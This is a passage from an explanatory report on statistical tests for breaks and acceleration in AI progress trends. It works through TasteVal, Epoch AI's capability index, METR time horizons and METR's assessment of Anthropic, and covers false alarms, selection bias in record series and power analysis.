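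CUSUM (cumulative sum) suits monitoring because it needs no candidate date. It adds up a fitted trend's forecast errors as new data arrive and raises an alarm when the total leaves a set range. For example, the next four releases score 3.6, 3.8, 7.9 and 8.1 points above the line fitted to the first six, for a total of 23.4. In ordinary regressions, CUSUM detects little besides changes in height, according to Hansen (1992), while a variant that adds up squared errors mainly detects changes in noise. Tests that don't model the break can also lose power as the break gets larger, because it inflates the estimate of the noise.

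Bayesian methods give each date a probability instead of picking one. The last column of the table shows these probabilities for the ten releases, assuming exactly one break and no prior preference for any date or line. The best date gets only 45%. Testing whether there was a break at all is harder with these methods, because the result depends on how large a change the analyst expected before seeing the data.

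### Correlated errors and unequal noise

The simple versions of these methods assume that errors are independent and have equal variance. AI scores may well violate both assumptions. Successive models from one developer share data and methods, so if one scores above the trend, the next is likely to do so too. Weak models can also have much noisier scores than strong ones, particularly on a logarithmic scale.

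| Method | Neighbouring errors are alike | Some scores are noisier |
|---|---|---|
| Chow and sup-F | Runs of high or low scores look like breaks | Too many false positives if the shorter segment is noisier |
| Kinked line | Error ranges for the kink and slopes are too narrow | Noisy scores pull the kink towards them |
| Several breaks, BIC | Extra breaks follow the runs | Extra breaks appear in the noisy stretch |
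| CUSUM | The total drifts and causes false alarms | A noisy stretch can cause an alarm by itself |
| Bayesian | Too much probability falls on a few dates | A change in noise can pass for a change in trend |

When the noise differs between segments, Hansen recommends replacing the $F$-test with a Wald test, which can give each segment its own error variance. This matters for the growth data, where the evidence for a break in the growth equation disappeared under the bootstrap, but the evidence for a change in the size of the fluctuations was very strong, with a statistic of 16.0 against a 1% threshold of 12.2.

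Correlated errors are harder to handle. Robust versions of the tests have to estimate the correlation first, and they can still reject too often when the correlation is strong. An ordinary bootstrap doesn't help, because shuffling the residuals destroys their order. Resampling whole blocks of neighbouring residuals preserves the order within each block. In *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, Vera-Valdés (2026) found that this cut the false positive rate of a nominal 5% test from about 10% to 6% in monthly temperature data. But that series had 672 months, and 17 models are too few to divide into useful blocks.

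### TasteVal: a break in one measure

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) applied a sup-F test to an AI trend and documented the steps in unusual detail. The benchmark measures how well a model designs machine-learning experiments and learns from the results. The model describes the experiments, and a second AI system, the same in every run, writes the code and carries them out. Each run gets 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Every model attempted each of the eight tasks six times, except that the two newest models refused one task. The baseline for each task is the best attempt from a pool of 24 human experts.

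The compute multiplier measures speed by comparing how much chip time the model and the expert each needed to reach the worse of their two final scores. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. The performance multiplier compares only final scores, on a scale where a naive solution gets 0 and the expert gets 1.

| Model | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
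| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

The researchers fitted lines to the logarithm of each multiplier for 17 frontier models, testing a break at every release date that left at least three models on each side. For the compute multiplier, the largest $F$ was 26.5, at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. Two lines explained 96% of the variance, compared with 82% for one. As a rough check, the drop in the unexplained share from 0.18 to 0.04 gives $F = (0.14/2)/(0.04/13)$, or about 23. Rounding can account for the difference from 26.5.

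To judge significance, they ran the same scan on 3,000 series resampled from the residuals of the single-line fit, which gave p < 0.001. The doubling time fell from 14.0 months before the break (95% interval 6.6 to 54) to 3.0 months after it (1.7 to 5.0). This bootstrap draws residuals independently, so correlation between the residuals of successive models would make the p-value too small, although an $F$ of 26.5 leaves a wide margin for that error.

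For the performance multiplier, the scan also peaked at GPT-5.2, but with an $F$ of only 7.2 and a bootstrap p-value of 0.12. If someone had named that date in advance, the ordinary Chow test would have given p = 0.008, and they would have confidently reported a break. The researchers instead kept a single trend line, with a doubling time of 14.6 months.

The same runs can produce both results because scores rise slowly late in a run. Suppose an expert's score rises by 0.1 with every doubling of compute and reaches 1.0 after 40 hours. A model that learns the same way but twice as fast has a compute multiplier of 2 and ends at 1.1, while one that learns four times as fast has a compute multiplier of 4 and ends at 1.2. Similarly, the actual compute multiplier rose 2.7-fold from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, while the performance multiplier rose by 13%. A forecaster needs the compute multiplier to estimate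 how much chip time AI researchers could save, but its break doesn't show that the quality of their final results also began to improve faster.

### How firm the TasteVal break is

A second bootstrap measured how much the results depend on the particular tasks and runs. It resampled the tasks, then the runs within each task, and searched for the break again each time. The search placed the break at GPT-5.2 in 48% of 1,000 draws and at GPT-5.4 in 20%, with most of the rest at Opus 4.7 or Opus 4.5. The evidence that progress on this measure sped up is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the speedup began with GPT-5.2. The benchmark also tested GPT-5.2 below its highest reasoning setting, but tested the other reasoning models at theirs. A higher score for GPT-5.2 would have made the jump at that date larger and the slope afterwards gentler.

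Later data may not settle the date. In the standard theory, only observations near a break help to locate it, and the number of frontier models released around December 2025 is fixed. The estimated uncertainty of a date also depends on the method. For the weak break in US growth, Hansen obtained a 90% interval of 1979 to 1982 with one method and 1981 to 2011 with another.

Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the analysis under a range of changes, and the median doubling time after the break stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months. Replacing the two lines with one kinked line gave 2.5 months, so the speed-up doesn't depend on allowing a level jump. The break was significant in at least 91% of draws under every change except leaving out the two newest models, which lowered the share to 82%. Cutting the runs short lengthened the doubling time, but it stayed within the original interval with at least 10 hours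 of compute.

Another concern is how the benchmark puts weak and strong models on one scale. A single reference can't measure both, because every run that ends below the expert's first submission gets the same compute multiplier on that task, however bad it is. The researchers therefore used three references: GPT-4, the human experts and Opus 5.0. They compared each model with the reference closest to it in release date, assigning the experts the release date of Opus 4.8. They calculated the conversion rate between neighbouring references from models that could be measured against both. The method assumes that this rate is the same at every score level, but the rate varied up to ninefold between tasks.

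A wrong conversion rate would shift all the models on one side of a handover up or down together, which could bend the series. But neither handover falls at GPT-5.2. The first came roughly a year earlier, around the start of 2025, and the second comes after Opus 4.8. Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.8 are all measured against the human experts, so comparing them needs no conversion. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8, the multiplier rose sevenfold in less than a year, which would have taken more than three years at the old rate. Chaining can't have produced this rise, though it may have tilted parts of the trend.

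The floor in each comparison is harder to rule out as a cause of the break. o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 have multipliers of 0.08 to 0.12, close to 0.05, the level below which the researchers don't trust a reference to link models. If these models often finished below the expert's first submission, they could have improved without their multipliers rising, which would make the trend before the break look too flat. One of the researchers' checks compares every model directly with the experts, which avoids the conversion rates but makes this problem worse.

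The compute multiplier also breaks at GPT-5.2 when plotted against the ECI instead of the release date ($F$ = 14.5, p = 0.003). It doubled every 15.7 ECI points before the break and every 4.6 afterwards. If both measures recorded general capability equally, a speed-up in general capability would not produce this break. Either skill at designing experiments began to rise faster than general capability, or the compute multiplier stretches the upper part of the scale. The second explanation is plausible because the performance multiplier shows no clear break.

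### Smooth acceleration also fails the test

Even a perfectly measured series can produce a significant break where nothing sudden happened. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on accelerate steadily and contain no noise. Splitting the series in the middle gives an $F$ of 54 for the first 10 squares, 125 for the first 20 and 273 for the first 40, so the false break appears more certain as the analyst collects more data.

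Vera-Valdés proved a general version of this in a study of whether global warming has sped up. The theorem covers trends that grow like $t\log t$ or like $t$ raised to a power above 1, with stationary errors. For these trends, fitting two lines instead of one reduces the sum of squared residuals by at least a fixed share, however long the series (about 94% for $t^2$). The $F$-statistic depends on this share multiplied by the length of the series, so it grows without limit, and the probability of rejecting a single line approaches 1. If the true trend is straight, the share shrinks towards zero and $F$ stays bounded. A rejection therefore rules out one straight line, but it doesn't show that the trend changed suddenly or that anything happened on the estimated date.

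A smooth curve also fits the ten releases nearly as well as a break does. A quadratic's squared residuals sum to 11.3, and its BIC is 8.2, compared with 7.5 for two lines and 6.6 for the kink.

Testing for curvature doesn't require a break date. Vera-Valdés added a curved term, either $t^2$ or $t\log t$, to a straight line and tested whether its coefficient was zero. After adjustments for El Niño and solar activity, the coefficient was positive and significant in all five major temperature records from 1970 to 2025. But a sudden slope change also produces a significant coefficient, so the test can't distinguish one from gradual curvature. Vera-Valdés therefore treats the result as evidence only that the warming rate has increased, not that temperatures followed a particular curve.

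In the temperature study, Vera-Valdés also repeated the test as data accumulated, as AI researchers do after each major release. The test was run on 432 overlapping periods, each a month longer than the last. Without a correction for this repetition, acceleration appeared significant in all five records by 2023, and in some as early as 2016 or 2017. With the correction, only three reached significance, six to seven and a half years later than they had without it.

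TasteVal's compute multiplier leaves the same ambiguity. Its residuals from a single line are positive at both ends and negative in the middle, which either a break or a steadily steepening curve would produce. Researchers can distinguish the two by repeating the scan as new models arrive. The estimated date should stay near December 2025 if the break is real, but on a smooth curve it tends to move later as the series grows. For the squares, it is always the midpoint of the data. Researchers can also compare how well the broken line and the smooth curve predict later releases.

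Whether the trend broke or is accelerating smoothly affects forecasts. Jaffe and Sherburn put their post-break rate into the AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI could speed up its own development. The share of simulations in which better research taste alone makes progress faster and faster rose from 51% to 88%. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that the new rate stays constant. If the trend is accelerating smoothly, the 3.0-month doubling time is only an average since December 2025, and the current doubling time is already shorter.

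## False alarms, missed breaks and the choice of models

Break tests could come to influence safety decisions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) treats a break in the progress trend as a possible trigger for extra safety measures, and argues that faster progress could justify them whatever its cause. Under such a rule, a false positive would burden a developer with unnecessary measures, and a missed break would leave it without safeguards it needs. Both errors can be common when a test uses only one or two dozen models. Their rates depend on the noise in the scores, the number of models on each side of the break, and how the analyst chose the models.

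### Fast detection and frequent false alarms

Ho and colleagues measured false alarms and missed breaks by simulating trends in which they knew whether progress had sped up. In their example settings, 600 models appear over ten years, and capability rises linearly until the start of 2027, then faster. The 30 benchmarks get harder at a constant pace. Each model is tested on a random quarter of them, and scores below 5% or above 95% are discarded. The researchers estimated capabilities from the remaining scores and fitted a line with one bend, mainly to the frontier models, estimating the date of the bend from the data. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend was large enough relative to the slope before it.

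When every model's progress doubled in speed and noise was moderate, detection took two to three months. Noise had the largest effect. When it rose from half to four times the baseline level, detection took 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did, but the size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

When nothing changed, the method still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. Suppose progress speeds up in 20 periods out of 100, and the method detects all 20. At that average rate, it would also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80 periods, so about three in five alarms would be false.

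The false alarm rate is so high because the rule checks the ratio of two slopes, not whether noise could have produced that ratio. Suppose progress is steady at 10 points a year, one model comes out each month, and the noise in scores has a standard deviation of 2 points. With four models after the supposed break, the new slope has a standard error of nearly 11 points a year. Even if the analyst knows the old rate of progress exactly, there is an 18% chance that the new one looks at least twice as fast. With ten models, the chance is less than 1 in 10,000. A significance test would require a much larger ratio from four models than from ten.

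A fixed cutoff for the ratio can also miss real changes. If progress exactly doubles and the cutoff is 2, an unbiased estimate falls below the cutoff about half the time, however many models there are. On real scores, the ratio was 1.95, which does not count as a detection even though it is practically the same evidence as 2.05.

The detection times may also be optimistic. The formula in the paper's appendix adds noise only to models released before the break. If the code does the same, the new slope is easier to detect than in real data. Ho and colleagues recommend the method only as a monitoring tool, to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. They call it ad hoc and suggest borrowing from the literature on time series and sequential testing. One such method is a sup-F test with a bootstrap, which sets its threshold according to the noise.

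### Why records run high

Many progress trends include only record-setting models. When Epoch AI dated an acceleration to April 2024, for example, it narrowed 149 models to the 17 that had set records. This selection favours models with lucky scores. If several models are equally good and each score has a random error, the highest score probably belongs to a model whose error was positive. If the errors are normally distributed, the expected highest score rises with the number of models.

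| Equally good models | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best score, in standard deviations above the true level | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 |

If developers release comparable models at a constant rate, the record is too high by a constant amount, but its slope is right. If releases become more frequent, the record rises faster than capability does. Suppose capability rises by 8 points a year and the noise is 2 points. If developers go from releasing one comparable model a quarter to ten a quarter over a year, the record gains an extra 3.1 points, and the year's progress looks like about 11 points instead of 8. Once the release rate settles, the record rises by 8 points a year again.

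Releases near the frontier have become more frequent. In Epoch AI's data of September 2026, three models broke the record or came within 5 points of it in the year after GPT-4's release, and twelve did so in the first half of 2026. But more frequent releases are unlikely to explain the whole 2024 acceleration. Epoch AI estimates that growth rose from about 8 to 15 points a year, which puts the record roughly 12 points above the old trend by the end of 2025. If the noise in scores has a standard deviation of 2 points, that gap is six standard deviations, while noise among even a thousand equally good models would raise the expected record by only 3.2 standard deviations.

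Falling noise has the opposite effect. Older models tend to have less precise scores, which inflates early records more than recent ones. With five comparable models, if noise fell from 3 points to 1.5, it would hide nearly 2 points of real progress.

A single lucky high score can also flatten the trend for a long time, because later models with lower scores drop out of the series. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126.2 in the September 2026 data, with a 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1. It held the record for almost a year, until Claude 3 Opus beat it by 0.3 points. The June 2023 version scores 121.9, so the March score may be partly luck, although the two versions may also differ in ability.

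GPT-4 is the first of ten record-holders among models not trained to reason at length, and a line through all ten rises by 6.4 points a year. If GPT-4's score were at the bottom of its interval, two more versions of GPT-4 would also count as record-holders, and the line would rise by 8.8 points a year. The record among reasoning models has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That is 2.2 times the rate for the other models with GPT-4's estimated score, but only 1.6 times with the lower score.

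### Other ways to choose the models

In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI checked its results with three alternatives to the usual record series. One kept only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Choosing models by name avoids most of the bias towards lucky scores, but probably not all of it, because developers can see benchmark results before they name a model. This series also leaves out strong models from other developers.

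The second alternative assigns each day the best score so far. This series lags behind what developers can achieve, and the lag shrinks as releases become more frequent. If capability rises by 8 points a year, the series is 4 points behind on average when a new record arrives once a year, but less than 1 point behind when one arrives every two months. A switch from yearly to two-monthly records therefore looks like a burst of progress.

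The third alternative, daily interpolation, removes this lag by drawing straight lines between successive records. But it uses the same record scores, so it doesn't remove the bias towards lucky scores. It also turns a couple of dozen releases into more than a thousand daily values, and a test that treated these as independent would greatly understate the uncertainty. Epoch AI instead used the daily values to compare forecasting errors, and its main conclusions were the same for all four versions of the data.

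The choice of developers can also affect the result. In a November 2026 assessment, summarised by the website Globaia, METR fitted a trend to the scores of Anthropic's released and internal models on the company's own version of the ECI. The scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards, a ratio of 1.9 with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR added other developers' models, the ratio fell to 1.4, which is outside that interval.

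METR offers two interpretations. If Anthropic trailed the frontier in 2025, some of its later speed came from catching up, and 1.4 is closer to the truth. If other developers had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, 1.4 is too low. A statistical interval can't show which is right, because it describes the scatter among the chosen models and leaves out uncertainty about which models to choose.

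Differences in test conditions can also distort a trend. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that scores can depend on the software around a model and on how much computing power it may use to answer. Testing only new models with better software exaggerates recent progress if that software would also help older models.

### Allowing for measurement error

Analysts can also keep the usual models but treat their scores as uncertain. An ordinary regression gives equal weight to the scores of GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1, although GPT-4's interval is 9 points wide and o1's is 3. For its September 2026 trend, Epoch AI refitted the line to 500 bootstrap versions of the index, so that errors in the scores widened the range around the line.

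For the earlier analysis of 149 models, Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the models and identified the record-holders again each time. The best estimate of the speed-up was 1.85 times, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1. The interval for the date of the speed-up ran from March 2023 to August 2024.

Neither bootstrap removes the bias in the record scores. Adding fresh noise to the scores and picking the highest again selects for luck a second time. Resampling the models leaves out about 37% of them each time, often including some of the record-holders.

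A model that treats true capability as unknown can correct the bias. If true capabilities vary around the trend with variance $\tau^2$, and a score has error variance $s^2$, the best estimate of a model's capability is

$$\text{trend} + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,(\text{score} - \text{trend})$$

If $\tau$ and $s$ are both 2 points, a model that scores 6 points above the trend probably has a true score only about 3 points above it. The noisier the score, the closer this estimate is to the trend. The analyst should fit the trend to all comparable models, because a line through the record-holders alone is already too high.

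The forum user Korenblit fitted a measurement-error model to METR's time horizons, allowing for mistakes in the estimated task lengths. In the best fit, the trend bent in early 2024 and was more than seven times as steep afterward as before. When Korenblit combined the bent trend with a straight line to get the best predictions, the bent trend received only 64% of the weight, which Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win". If the only test had been whether the slope ratio exceeded 2, the same fit would have counted as a large acceleration.

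### Placebo dates

In a placebo test, the analyst runs the same procedure at dates when nothing relevant happened. If those dates produce breaks just as large, the break at the date of interest is weak evidence of a real change.

In *Coupled-NeuralHP*, Rafe and Das (2026) applied this test to the relationship between AI patent publications and Google searches for 20 AI-related terms. Their data concern exposure to innovation and the public's response, not what AI models can do. For each month of 2022, they took the 12 months before and the 12 months after, and scored how much predictions improved when they fitted separate models to the two halves instead of one model to the whole window. Four of the months contained milestones (the releases of DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT, and the White House's AI Bill of Rights), and the other eight served as placebos.

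February 2022, a placebo month, ranked first, and ChatGPT's month ranked 11th of 12. A negative score means that splitting the data made predictions worse, and the average score was −2.09 for the milestones and −2.26 for the placebos. Rafe and Das conclude that there was no robust break at any milestone.

However, the test had little power, as they partly acknowledge. Only two of the twelve months had positive scores, perhaps because a year of data is too little to fit a separate model. Neighbouring windows also share 23 of their 24 months, so a real break in November would affect the score for December, a placebo month. ChatGPT's month would have had an 11% chance of scoring higher than all eight placebos by luck, so even that result would not have reached the 5% level. To reach it, an event has to score higher than at least 19 placebos.

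The result also depends on the statistic. The month of ChatGPT's release ranked first by the size of the change in the fitted relationship between patents and searches, a measure the score did not include. An analyst who chose the statistic after seeing both results could have reported either conclusion.

As a placebo check on a capability trend, an analyst could run the test only on models released before the suspected break, or at the release dates of less notable models. But frontier models now come out every few weeks, so few dates are far from a frontier release. The analyst can instead use simulated series without a break as placebos, then add a break to the simulations to estimate how often the test would find a real one.

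### Estimating power before looking for a break

Suppose progress speeds up from 8 to 16 points a year, with no jump in level. A new record-holder appears every two months, and the data begin two years before the change. The table shows how often a test at the 5% level would detect the change if the analyst knew its date and the size of the noise.

| Record-holders since the change | Noise of 1 point | 2 points | 4 points |
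|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (six months) | 80% | 29% | 11% |
| 6 (one year) | over 99% | 86% | 33% |
| 12 (two years) | over 99% | over 99% | 80% |

In the September 2026 data, record-holders scatter around their trend lines by about 2 points for non-reasoning models and just over 1 point for reasoning models. The underlying scores may well be noisier, because a record series can never fall.

If searching for the break date raises the significance threshold from 1.96 to 3 standard errors, the test's power with 2-point noise falls from 86% to 52% at one year after the break, and from 29% to 5% at six months. Reliable detection is therefore unrealistic for a series like this within two or three months, when only one or two new record-holders have appeared.

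An analyst can estimate the power for a particular dataset by simulation before testing the real scores:

1. Choose the scale, the rule for selecting models, the test, and the smallest change that would matter, such as a doubling of the rate.
2. Generate artificial scores for all the models, not just the record-holders, at their real release dates. Use a straight trend, realistic differences between models, and the measurement error of each score.
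3. Select models by the chosen rule and run the whole test, including the search for a date. The share of artificial datasets with a reported break is the false positive rate. With 2,000 datasets, a true rate of 5% will usually come out between 4% and 6%. If the rate is too high, raise the threshold for significance.
4. Add the smallest change that would matter and repeat. The share of datasets with a reported break is now the power. Try several dates, including some near the end of the series.
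5. Repeat both simulations with more noise and with similar errors in successive models. If the plan is to run the test again after every release, simulate that too.
6. Test the real scores. If the power was low and the test finds no break, report the result as inconclusive, and use the simulation to estimate how many more releases the test needs.

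## Whether frontier progress sped up in 2024 and again in 2025

Researchers have reported two recent speed-ups in AI progress. Several analyses place one in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. METR found the other in the models that Anthropic has built since October 2025. Benchmark scores have clearly risen faster since 2024, although the date and form of the change are uncertain. The evidence for the second speed-up comes mostly from one company's data, much of which is secret.

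### Estimates of the 2024 speed-up

Kwa and colleagues were the first to notice the change, in METR's time horizons. Epoch AI later fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of models that set ECI records, and estimated that the slope changed on 8 April 2024. The table compares the main estimates.

| Measure | Earlier rate | Later rate | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, one bent line | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | 1.85 times |
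| ECI, separate lines for non-reasoning and reasoning models | 6.4 points a year | 14.2 points a year | 2.2 times |
| Time horizon, original tasks | Doubling every 207 days | Doubling every 109 days | 1.9 times |
| Time horizon, revised tasks | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every 89 days | 2.2 times |

Ho and colleagues got a ratio of 1.95 on real scores, but their method falsely detected a speed-up in 38% of simulations that had none. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimates that horizons grew about 3-fold a year before 2024 and 10-fold a year since, a 2.1-fold speed-up on a log scale. Epoch AI's own bent-line fit for time horizons gives a smaller speed-up of 40%, starting later, in October 2024. These analyses use many of the same models, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than six separate measurements would be.

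Epoch AI located the bend in the ECI by trying 5,000 dates and keeping the one that gave the smallest sum of squared residuals. It then compared the bent line with a straight one using BIC and the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds a fixed penalty of 2 points per parameter. The bent line scored better by 3.4 points on BIC and 5.2 on AIC. These figures imply that the bend removes about 42% of the squared residuals by adding two parameters. An ordinary F-test would give p = 0.03, without accounting for how the 17 record-holders were selected.

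Epoch AI also resampled the record-holders 2,000 times. The bent line scored better than the straight line in 90% of the resamples on AIC and about 80% on BIC, but that doesn't mean the break has a 90% chance of being real. If the true trend were straight and the bend had appeared by chance, most of the resamples would still contain it. A bootstrap that simulates scores from a straight line, like the one Jaffe and Sherburn ran on TasteVal, would be a better test.

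The date of the bend is also puzzling, because its 90% interval ends in August 2024 and the first reasoning models came out that September. One likely reason for the early date is that Epoch AI's fit required the two lines to meet. Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis fits separate lines, and its reasoning trend starts 4.7 points above the non-reasoning trend, a gap of about nine months of progress at the old rate. The reasoning line, extended backwards, meets the other in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model existed. A line that can bend but not jump has to steepen early to make up the gap, so the April date is weak evidence that something other than reasoning models caused the speed-up.

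### Eight curves on four measures

In its April 2026 report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI tested which kind of curve would have best predicted later models' results. It used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two indexes of its own, one for maths and one for WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

The maths index combines questions from several competitions and benchmarks, including the very hard FrontierMath. It applies the ECI's equation to individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. For WeirdML, Epoch AI first adjusted the scores for guessing and for questions on which perfect accuracy is impossible. For example, if guessing gives 25% and the ceiling is 95%, a raw score of 60% counts as 50%.

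It then fitted eight curves to each measure, with $t$ as the time since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula or rule |
|---|---|
| Single line | $a + bt$ |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | One line, or a line with one break if BIC prefers it |
| Log-augmented line | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$, with $c \ge 0$ |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$, with $c \ge 0$ |
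| Power law | $a + b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p > 1$ |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$, with $c > 0$ |
| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$, which becomes infinite at $t_0$ |

Because the time horizons are already logarithms, the exponential curve here means that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking.

Epoch AI fitted each curve only to models released up to an early cutoff date (June 2024 for the ECI) and measured its error in predicting all later ones. It then repeatedly added one observation to the fitting data and made a new forecast, until no later data remained. This expanding-window method penalises flexible curves that fit noise, because fitting noise usually makes forecasts worse. Before comparing the curves, Epoch AI chose the error over the next six months as its main criterion. It also recorded errors for the next observation and over three, nine and twelve months.

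Epoch AI did all this for the record-holders and for the three alternative series described earlier. To check whether the top-ranked curve depended on particular data points, it dropped each observation in turn (or each block of 10% of the days, for daily data). It also counted a curve among the best-performing if that curve beat the top-ranked one in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal test.

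Using separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall across the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as the others, so both the level and the slope changed. But several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, and Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate.

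The label "reasoning" covers several changes that arrived within a few months. Developers began to use more computing power when models answer and to use more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. A break in the trend at this point can't show which of these changes mattered most. The forecasts also provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests would, because successive windows are tested on many of the same releases. Windows that end before September 2024 contain no reasoning models, so they can't help estimate a separate reasoning trend.

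A single line fit the WeirdML results best. Models on that benchmark get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. An equally good explanation is that the series is too short to give the test much statistical power. The result therefore neither proves that the acceleration is narrow nor counts as a failed replication.

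The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and maths. Developers have targeted both, and both are convenient for reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

Later models have so far kept to the faster trend. In the September 2026 data, a line fitted to the eleven reasoning record-holders up to March 2026 would have predicted scores of 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April and 161.1 for Claude Fable 5 in June. The models actually scored 161.7 and 162.5. On the old non-reasoning trend, the frontier would have reached only about 144 by then. No model released between June and mid-August beat Claude Fable 5, but two-month gaps between records are normal in this series.

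### The plateau hypothesis

None of Epoch AI's eight curves is S-shaped. Only the split and the piecewise line could have bent downwards, so the comparison was mostly between steady progress and acceleration. In their February 2026 S-curve paper, Ge and colleagues considered the alternative that progress was about to slow.

Besides the single S-curve described earlier, they propose that a model's time horizon $h$ is the product of two technologies:

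$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

Here $d$ is the release date, $b$ is the strength of the base model, and $r$ is the strength of its reasoning training, which counts only for reasoning models. If both follow S-curves, reasoning can become the main source of growth just as base models level off, and the total can look exponential until reasoning levels off too. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this view, exponential growth continues only if new breakthroughs keep arriving.

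That is a reasonable account of how technologies develop, but the statistical evidence for it is weak because the paper compares models by their mean squared error, in minutes, on the same data it used to fit them.

| Fitted model | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | 512 |
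| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 |

The single S-curve has by far the lowest error, partly because it is the only model fitted by minimising that error. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. In squared minutes, missing a 160-minute horizon by 20% adds about 1,000 to the total, while predicting twice GPT-4's 5-minute horizon adds about 25. The last row also shows that these errors are weak evidence about the shape of progress. When $\gamma_2$ is close to zero, the two-exponential model becomes a simple exponential like METR's, so it should be able to fit at least as well. Its error is eight times larger because Ge and colleagues estimated it from success on individual tasks.

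They acknowledge that errors from different fitting methods aren't directly comparable, that their model has more parameters than METR's, and that they aren't offering a rigorous forecast. Even so, a curve with an inflection point in the past has a ceiling, and results from later models can test it.

An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 91 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had one of 110 minutes in July. A curve that passes close to both and has its inflection point in June must level off at roughly 200 minutes. Epoch AI's copy of the METR data lists a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same tasks. Anthropic released that model five days after the newest one in the paper's sample and eleven weeks before the paper. The estimate has a wide interval, from 109 to 1,225 minutes, so it doesn't refute the curve by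 itself.

Later models contradicted the simple S-curve within months. METR's revised tasks raised GPT-5's time horizon by about half, and a similar adjustment would put the curve's ceiling near five hours. Lee reports that the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice as long as GPT-5.2's. Even the low end of the interval for Claude Mythos Preview is 8.5 hours.

The two-part version is harder to rule out. Under its dates, reasoning had reached only half its ceiling in June 2026 and the base model had less than a doubling left, so horizons could still grow up to fourfold after that before levelling off. METR's older task suite can't test this because its measurements aren't reliable above 16 hours. But in a November 2026 update that uses longer tasks, Kinniment and colleagues describe the capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly, which doesn't fit a plateau.

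Another problem is that the simplified version the paper analyses, a product of evenly spaced S-curves, cannot produce an acceleration like the one in 2024. On a log scale, the growth rate of each S-curve only falls, so the growth rate of their product also only falls, though the product can have a long, nearly straight stretch. The fuller model can produce an acceleration because its reasoning term switches on abruptly with the first reasoning models.

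### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The claim of a second break comes mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). METR staff worked with Anthropic from August to October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training and computing data, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about fifteen employees.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), quotes the main results. Besides the 1.9-fold speed-up on the AECI described earlier (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), METR gives an overall judgement, which is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

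That wider range is a judgement rather than a confidence interval, but it is probably the better guide. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that different analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean almost no speed-up. If METR chose October 2025 after seeing the curve bend there, the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is also too narrow unless it accounts for that choice.

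Anthropic had already published its own estimates in system cards. According to thezvi, the card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before thezvi's article, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic hasn't released. The three figures are weak evidence that the speed-up is itself increasing, because the 1.5 was only a lower bound, the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 comes from adding models, and the interval around METR's estimate contains all three.

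### A jump at Mythos or a faster trend

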